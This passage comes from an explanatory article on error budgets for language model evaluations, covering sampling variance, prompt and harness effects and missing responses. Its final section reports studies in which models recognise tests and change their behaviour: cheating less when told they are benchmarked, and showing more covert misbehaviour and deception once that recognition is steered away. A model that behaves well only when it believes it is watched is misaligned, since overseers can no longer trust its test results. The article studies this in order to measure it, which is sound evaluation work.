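Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency between runs. NIST gives the example of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A group of models averaged about 83% on each. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they answered each question less consistently, but their scores varied less between questions. Reruns would therefore help more with the logic task, while extra questions would help more with the table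 task.

The within-item correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between items. Substituting it into the formula gives

variance = (total variance)/(nK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance that nK independent responses would have.

In the example, the total variance of a yes-or-no score with an average of 4.75% is 0.0475 × 0.9525 = 0.0452. If all 2,000 responses were independent, the standard error would be 0.48 percentage points. If the within-request correlation is instead one third, the design effect with 4 runs per request is 1 + 3 × ⅓ = 2, and the standard error is 0.67 points. The 95% margin grows from ±0.9 to ±1.3 points, and the 2,000 responses carry as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

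A correlation of one third could arise if the assistant violated the rules in 36.5% of its answers to 65 of the requests and never on the other 435. An evaluator who has four runs of each request can estimate the correlation, which may well be higher than one third. Wang found that on many tests of correctness, the success rates on individual questions follow a distribution that implies a correlation of one half. That correlation would raise the standard error here to 0.75 points.

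If the evaluator cares only about these 500 requests, the σ_item² term drops out and the standard error is 0.39 points. The naive margin of ±0.9 is therefore a little too wide for the fixed set, where it should be ±0.8, and much too narrow for requests in general, where it should be ±1.3.

### Why reruns cannot replace items

Reruns shrink only the term with K in it. The table shows what 2,000 responses buy when the within-request correlation is one third.

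| Requests | Runs of each | Design effect | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 20 | 7.3 | 1.29 |

If the evaluator could collect another 2,000 responses, running the same 500 requests eight times each would lower the standard error from 0.67 to 0.61 points. Adding 500 new requests and running them four times each would lower it to 0.48. Even with unlimited reruns, the standard error for the original 500 requests would never fall below 0.55.

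*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this decomposition to language model evaluations when most published scores had no error bars. The paper works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, which also implies a correlation of one third. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

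Evaluators sometimes try to remove run noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. This removes the run noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and users may never encounter the setting being measured.

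### Intervals that count only reruns

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 95% intervals for the model's pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI computed them with a bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many random redraws of the data. This bootstrap redrew only the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. The card acknowledges that this leaves out variation between problems and can make the intervals too narrow for very small datasets.

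That warning is too mild for anyone who wants to generalise. Both parts of the variance are inversely proportional to the number of items, so a rerun-only interval omits the same share of the variance with 5,000 items as with 50. Running each item more times increases the omitted share. In the example, with 4 runs per request, a rerun-only 95% interval would contain the true rate for requests in general about 74% of the time. With 100 runs per request, the interval would be much narrower and would contain the true rate only about 22% of the time.

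The same card reports results from SecureBio, an outside group that ran each of its biology tests ten times. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 41.4 ± 1.7% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where 1.7 is the standard deviation across the ten runs. Variation between runs alone gives the ten-run average a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the test has about 350 questions marked right or wrong, like the virology set OpenAI itself used, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of about 2.0 points, and the combined standard error is 2.1.

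Wang criticises the published intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for the same omission. Newer ways of reporting results can hide it. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plots performance against the amount of reasoning instead of reporting a single score. If every point on the curve comes from the same problems, an unlucky choice of problems can shift the whole curve up or down, and its smoothness doesn't indicate how large that error is.

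The opposite mistake is to include every response but treat them all as independent, as in the naive ±0.9. The bootstrap in *Green Shielding* (2026) treats each question-run pair as an interchangeable observation, which makes the interval too narrow for generalising wherever a question has several runs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers clustered standard errors to avoid this. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, computes its leaderboard intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of individual trials. With only 14 tasks, these intervals can hardly be precise, but they include the variation between tasks, which reruns miss.

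### Items that share a source

Results can be correlated across requests, just as they are across runs of one request. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and an author of harmful requests may write ten versions of the same idea. A model that answers one of those questions correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, and a model that complies with one version of the idea is more likely to comply with the rest. The design effect is again 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source, replacing the number of runs K, and ρ is now the correlation between items from the same source.

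Miller measured the consequences with Anthropic's models on three tests. The clustered standard error adds up how far the scores from each source deviate together from the overall mean. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it was only 1.1 times the naive standard error. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 items gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, it was 3.05 times as large.

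In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. The standard deviation of one small model's score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but it contained the true score for 99% of the sets drawn from 100 templates and only 51% of those drawn from 10.

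Sources do not always matter this much. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, and for the typical AI system, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in outcomes. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Much of the difference between projects came from the difficulty of their tasks.

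Qiu also tested whether an evaluator could predict the loss of precision in advance. Using a correlation of 0.74 estimated from separate questions, the textbook design effect predicted that concentrating on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the comparison set of 100 included a large share of those available and so had less sampling error than the formula assumes. A formula that allowed for this predicted 3.5. An evaluator who draws most of a small pool can claim the same reduction in sampling error only if the results are meant to describe that pool alone.

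When an evaluation has very few sources, its own data are not enough to estimate how much the sources differ. Resampling whole projects gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. Qiu instead took the correlation from earlier systems' results on the same tasks and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, which raised their coverage to 94–95%. Three earlier systems gave nearly as good a prediction as ten, although individual systems varied around that prediction.

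A mixed model can also handle groups, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual version assumes equally strong correlation within every group. Miller's clustered standard error does not require this assumption, so it can be used when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others do not.

The evaluator in the example should therefore ask who wrote the 500 requests, and how. If the requests are 50 basic ideas in ten wordings each, and differences between ideas account for half of the variance between requests, the standard error is 1.3 points rather than 0.67, and the 95% margin is ±2.6.

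### Comparing two models on the same items

Much of the error in a score cancels when two models answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be hard, both scores fall, and the difference between them may hardly change. For models A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Suppose the evaluator tests a new version of the assistant, with a similar violation rate, on the same 500 requests. If the analysis treats the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.95 points. If the two versions' violation probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across requests, a paired analysis reduces the standard error to 0.60 points. Separate error bars for the two versions could overlap even when the paired difference is clearly significant.

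Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For an unpaired comparison of two similar models, the standard error is about 1.4 times that of one model's score. Wang also found that run noise usually exceeds item noise in paired comparisons. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions, so pairing removes most of the variation between items but none of the variation between runs.

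Reruns are therefore far more useful for comparing models than for estimating one model's rate. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one run each. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In the example, raising the number of runs from 4 to 16 would cut the standard error of the paired difference from 0.60 to 0.37 points.

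The pattern has exceptions. Item noise dominated on one programming test at a low temperature, and pairing helped less than usual on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so it is unclear whether refusals and deception follow the same pattern. Two assistants with different safety training might fail on quite different requests, in which case pairing would help little.

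An evaluator can also choose the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate how many questions that requires. Miller considers two models whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between them and no run noise. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, then takes 727 questions. (Miller reports 969, using a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12.) With 198 questions and realistic run noise, using ten runs instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

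### Small samples and zero failures

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on small evaluations by simulating tens of thousands of datasets with known true rates. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

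The formula fails when every score is the same. An assistant that commits no violations in 20 requests has an estimated violation rate of 0%, and the formula gives a margin of ±0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval (an adjusted formula for proportions) or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Both put the upper limit for 0 in 20 at about 16%.

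For small samples with grouped questions, only the Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with correct coverage. That test favoured the method, because the simulated data came from the model that the analysis assumed. On data simulated under other assumptions about the true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

Safety evaluators often see zero failures, which still lets them put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.99%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. In general, the bound after zero failures is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore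 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and one in 10 million takes about 30 million.

A short run of failures establishes little about an agent's success rate. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at a simulated network attack, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. When OpenAI later made 30 attempts, the agent succeeded once. All of these attempts were at one scenario, so even 300 failures would have bounded the success rate only for that scenario, not for network attacks in general.

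This bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials are 75 requests with four runs each, and the design effect is 2, they are equivalent to roughly 150 independent trials and the bound is about 2%. But a dataset with no failures contains no information about the correlation between runs, so the evaluator must get the design effect from another source. The safe choice is to count requests instead of responses. Zero failures on 75 independently chosen requests gives an upper bound of 3.9%, however strongly the runs of each request are correlated.

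## Error from prompts, harnesses and missing responses

All 2,000 responses in the example came from a single set-up, with the same text around each request, the same servers and the same time limit. More requests or runs in that set-up cannot show how much the 4.75% depends on it. They also would not correct for runs that returned nothing.

### The prompt as a survey question

Like a pollster wording a question, an evaluator writing a prompt chooses one of many suitable wordings, and the result depends partly on that choice.

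In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capital letters in a label, the punctuation after it or the numbering of the answer options. The largest difference in accuracy between two formats, among 53 tasks, was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The median gap between the best and the worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and for GPT-3.5 it was 6.4. Even these median gaps overstate the typical error, because they compare the two most extreme formats and widen as researchers try more of them.

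*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 200 paraphrases of the instructions for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On one task, a model ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

Most of these models were small by today's standards, and on most tasks Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the expected text.

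### Answers the scoring missed

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring. Seven models took six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions, and the results were scored in two ways. One method, common for multiple-choice tests, ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. The other has a judge read the written answers. Under the first method, the scores of Gemma-2, a small open model, on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different versions from 0.30 to 0.92.

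On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so the grader need not be a language model. The error came from the grading, so an evaluator should enter it in the budget as grader error and not again under prompts.

Individual answers still changed with the wording. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions, and gave the same mark every time for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond. Yet the averages barely changed, which suggests that a wording that makes a model get some questions wrong also makes it get others right.

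An error budget therefore has to separate two effects of wording. One is a shift in the whole score, with variance σ_w² across wordings. The other differs from item to item, with variance σ_iw². With V wordings and n items,

variance from wording = σ_w²/V + σ_iw²/(nV).

As with interviewers, adding items shrinks only the second term.

### Prompt sensitivity in recent models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It introduced typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, personas and paraphrases into well-known benchmarks. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

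| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typos still lower every model's performance, but paraphrases mostly do not, except for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues warn that a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying them up.

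Romanou and colleagues also report that these changes account for about half of the variance in individual answers for most open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Much of this effect may be specific to individual items, and averaging over several hundred items would largely remove that part. The reported shares are also upper bounds, as Romanou and colleagues say, because they ran each version once and cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. They also find that a single change alters the ranking of models in 63% of cases, but this result covers only six open models, and even a swap between two models with close scores counts.

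Scores shifted little in other measurements with recent models and clear instructions. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of one set-up varied about as much. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% for four wordings of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall result.

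Vague prompts can make scores depend heavily on wording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. On MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. With the fuller prompts, it averaged 57.0%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.6. The study tested only small Llama models, and on a news classification task the fuller prompts lowered accuracy for all of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in prompts for applications. Those that left requirements unstated were twice as likely to perform worse when the model or wording changed.

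The 76-point spread is therefore a poor guide to a current evaluation with clear instructions and a grader that can read the answers. In such an evaluation, rewording will often move the average by about a point, but the figure for GPT-5 was 5.7 points, so an evaluator should check the effect.

### When two wordings ask the same question

Averaging over wordings makes sense only if they are all versions of the same question. Romanou and colleagues require that a change in wording keep the correct answer the same and remove nothing needed to reach it. Messing's stricter rule also requires the versions to have the same answer format, use the same scoring method and call for the same amount of reasoning. "Reply with a letter" and "Think step by step, then reply with a letter" have the same correct answer but fail this rule, because the second prompt lets the model reason before it answers. The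 difference between their scores measures the effect of that reasoning, so it is a finding rather than noise.

Rewording harmful requests takes more care than rewording exam questions. Adding "I am a nurse" to an arithmetic problem doesn't change the answer, but adding it to a question about lethal doses may change whether the assistant should help. Before looking at any scores, an evaluator can check whether the same response would deserve the same grade under both versions. If it would not, the versions are separate items, and how much each should count depends on how often users send it.

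Typos pass this test, but treating them as random noise may be wrong. If real users make typos and the task pool has none, the score is biased, and averaging over ten typo-free wordings won't remove the bias.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator writes several equivalent versions of the text around the requests, and the assistant's true violation rates under these wordings have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Using only one wording raises the standard error from 0.673 points to √(0.673² + 0.3²) = 0.74, and the 95% margin from ±1.3 to ±1.4. The evaluator can undo most of this increase without collecting more responses by using a different wording for each of the four runs of a request. The wording then contributes 0.3/√4 = 0.15 points, and the standard error is 0.69.

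Wording accounts for only about 17% of the variance here. With 5,000 requests and still only one wording, it would account for two thirds.

The observed spread between wordings includes run noise, so it overstates the true standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the evaluator runs the same 500 requests four times under each wording, run noise gives the rates a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and the observed standard deviation would be about 0.49. The evaluator can recover the 0.3 by subtracting the variance of the run noise from the observed variance and taking the square root. (A later section covers a model that estimates all such components together.) If the product always uses one fixed system prompt, the evaluator should test with that prompt, and the budget needs no term for the spread between wordings.

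### The harness around an agent

An agent's set-up involves far more than the wording of its prompts. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out how the harness also selects what the model sees at each step and determines when the run stops. The harness can therefore omit an earlier error message, or end a run just before the model would have finished.

The choice of harness often has a large effect on scores. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that in a benchmark that held the prompt, budget and workspace fixed, the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, based on six agents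 run ten times each.

Harnesses can distort comparisons between models because some models gain more from them than others. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's. The order reverses in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral harness, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4%. These gaps are too small to prove much by themselves.

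Messing measured this effect more systematically by reanalysing 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard's published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, the omission that Wang criticised. Messing's intervals add the variation between tasks and the variation in how well a harness suits a particular model, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Messing's intervals separate none of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, whereas the published intervals separate 4.

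If the harness effect on each model's score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the effects on two models are independent, harness effects alone give the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points and a 95% margin of ±9.7. Neighbours on a leaderboard seldom differ by that much. Adding tasks would not reduce this margin while both models run in a single harness.

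Messing's 3.5 points is a standard deviation of what remains after removing the harness effect that all models share. It may look too small beside the 27.4 points in the other benchmark, because that difference between harnesses includes any shared effect. The same applies to *How good is your harness?*, which finds on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model.

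Time limits may explain part of the harness effect. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from OpenAI's harness to Terminus 2 lowered its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. The model could solve the tasks in either harness but was slower in Terminus 2.

Harness variation belongs in the budget only when a claim generalises over harnesses. A company that is about to buy one coding product needs only the score of that model in that harness. Anyone who says that one model is better than another, without naming a harness, is generalising over harnesses and needs Messing's wider interval. Even that interval treats the six harnesses as a random sample of all possible harnesses, which they are not. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on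 long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the harness is disclosed. It cites a case in which a new harness raised one model's Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

### Token budgets, providers and machines

An agent's score also depends on how many tokens it may use before the evaluator stops it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. On simulated attacks with many steps, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* notes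 that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all models levelled off within the standard budget.

For a claim about what a model can do, a tight budget is a downward bias, and repeating the evaluation will not expose it. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. A comparison at a small fixed budget will therefore understate progress. (How hard an evaluator should work to draw out a model's best performance is a question for a later section.)

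Open models run on many companies' servers, and Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA-Diamond differed between these providers for every open model it tested. Some providers rejected calls when traffic was heavy, and some cut answers off before they reached the advertised limit. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on an agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

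Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how computing resources affect benchmark results. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the memory and processing power in its specification and killed the task if it used more. The most generous had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate stayed within noise up to three times the specification, then rose to 6 percentage points above the strictest setting when there was no cap.

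The extra memory seems to have had two effects. Up to three times the specification, it prevented crashes, mostly on tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so preventing errors cannot explain the whole gain. The extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software libraries, which made the test easier. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points.

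Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match. This is a sensible rule for coding agents, but the 3-point figure comes from one company's tests, mainly on one benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 recalibrated its resources using Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours, and the best models now rarely run out of time.

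### Missing responses

Evaluations lose responses when a run times out, crashes, exceeds its output limit or hits a provider error. In a capability evaluation, a refusal also counts as missing because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The evaluator can score these runs as failures, drop them or run them again, and this choice can affect the result more than sampling error does.

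If 58 of 1,000 coding agent runs crash and 565 of the other 942 succeed, scoring the crashes as failures gives a success rate of 56.5%, while dropping them gives 60.0%. The true rate lies between 56.5% and 62.3%, depending on how many of the crashed runs would have succeeded. The formula for coverage bias gives the bias from dropping them, with the crashed runs as the uncovered part. If 10% of them would have succeeded, dropping them overstates the success rate by 0.058 × (60 − 10) = 2.9 points.

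The right treatment depends on why the response is missing. In Anthropic's strictest setting, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so scoring them as failures was close to correct. When a provider rejects calls in busy hours, the errors have little to do with the task, and scoring them as failures lowers the model's score because of the provider's traffic. Epoch AI scored such errors as failures when it compared providers, since reliability was part of the comparison. For its published model scores, it normally reruns until no errors remain. *When Agents Fail* (2026) points out that runs with errors sometimes succeed, so an evaluator should grade whatever the agent left behind before treating the run as missing.

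Evaluators sometimes drop whole tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that scores 70% on 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two tasks because of refusals, which makes scores easier to compare but means the benchmark no longer measures performance on those tasks.

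Rerunning requests that time out can bias the measured violation rate. Suppose an assistant refuses a request half the time and gives a long, harmful answer the other half, and the long answers always time out. If the evaluator reruns the request until a response arrives, every recorded response is a refusal, and the measured violation rate is 0% when the true rate is 50%. Dropping the timeouts also gives 0%, and only a longer time limit would fix the error.

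This could affect the running example, because refusals are short and harmful answers tend to be long. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 runs (2%) returned nothing and the grader marked them harmless. The recorded rate is 4.75%, and dropping the blanks would raise it only to 4.85%. But the rate would be 5.25% if a quarter of the missing responses would have been violations, and 6.75% if all of them would have been. The blanks could therefore change the result by more than the spread between wordings. Rerunning them with a higher limit would take little compute.

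Cut-off answers can also be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. Messing wrote a fifth wording for MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses then hit the length limit before giving an answer that could be scored. With the other four wordings, prompt-related terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. Adding the fifth and scoring its cut-off answers as wrong would raise that share to 70%. If the other components stayed the same, the prompt-related variance would be more than 80 times as large.

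Messing excludes the fifth wording because it breaks the rule that all versions must share an answer format. The exclusion is fair, but an evaluator who chose exclusions after seeing the scores could make any benchmark look stable by dropping the wordings whose scores differ. Evaluators therefore have to set the rule before they see the results, and they should report the number of cut-off answers under each wording next to the score.

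## Models that behave differently when tested

Every wording and harness an evaluator tries is still part of a test. If the model detects the test and acts differently because of it, changing the wording will not show how large the resulting error is. Survey researchers face a similar problem with people who adjust their answers to make a good impression.

### Socially desirable answers

People overstate how often they vote and understate how much they drink. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. It is a bias because most people who misreport on a given question do so in the same direction.

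Researchers can measure the error by checking answers against records, as with the food assistance records described earlier. But the check does not explain why the error occurred. Someone who fails to report the benefit may be embarrassed or may have forgotten it.

To isolate the effect of embarrassment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different ways of asking the same question. People tend to admit to more drug use on a private form than to an interviewer. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them. Half see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.25, the sensitive statement applies to about 15% of people, though nobody has admitted to it individually.

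The counterpart in AI is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, but it can. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave better because it is in a test, or worse because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Either change counts as measurement error.

### How researchers detect recognition

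The simplest method is to have a judge search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test and report how often they occur. This rate depends on what counts as a remark. The scoring rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged comments such as "this might be a test" but scores confident ones higher, so moving the cut-off changes the rate. The rate also depends on how a model tends to phrase things. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

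How often a model's output mentions being tested is only a lower bound on how often the model recognizes a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, with no clear sign that they are unaware of it the rest of the time.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

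They treat this as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The identity of the model that wrote the real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

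Developers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of six models. For each model, the best probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

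Anthropic's newest measure also tries to capture whether a model acts on its recognition that it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of recognition connect to a concrete choice the model made. According to system card figures reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In the same post, cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair objection, because an error budget needs the size of the change, and the 43% may include many choices that have nothing to do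 with safety.

Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing group Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What changes in behaviour

The closest thing to a record check comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that run into a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. They compared how often six models responded properly in tests and in comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so these evaluations made the models look less safe than they were. However, the test situations may have been harder than the real ones matched to them, and this kind of comparison cannot fully rule that out.

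Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate. The gap between behavior in tests and in real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective, though six models are too few to establish a correlation with confidence. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

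In a small experiment, a newer model cheated much less when told it was in a benchmark, which is the kind of change evaluators fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with an obvious way to cheat and added one line at the top: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The line also hints at the test's objective, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's finding that the fact of being tested has little effect by itself.

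Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by altering the associated activations while the model runs, which is called steering. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described results in which removing this recognition increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. In one of his examples, suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to fewer remarks about tests and more misaligned behaviour.

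Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, were milder. Steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, and had limited effects elsewhere. On Opus 4.7, steering raised deception slightly more than on earlier models, but the effect was still modest.

Another explanation from Anthropic is that the model's reasoning about whether it is being tested may help it detect attempted misuse, in which case the same reasoning would occur with a real criminal. Steering would then remove a safeguard that works in real use, and the extra misbehaviour would overstate the bias of the ordinary test.

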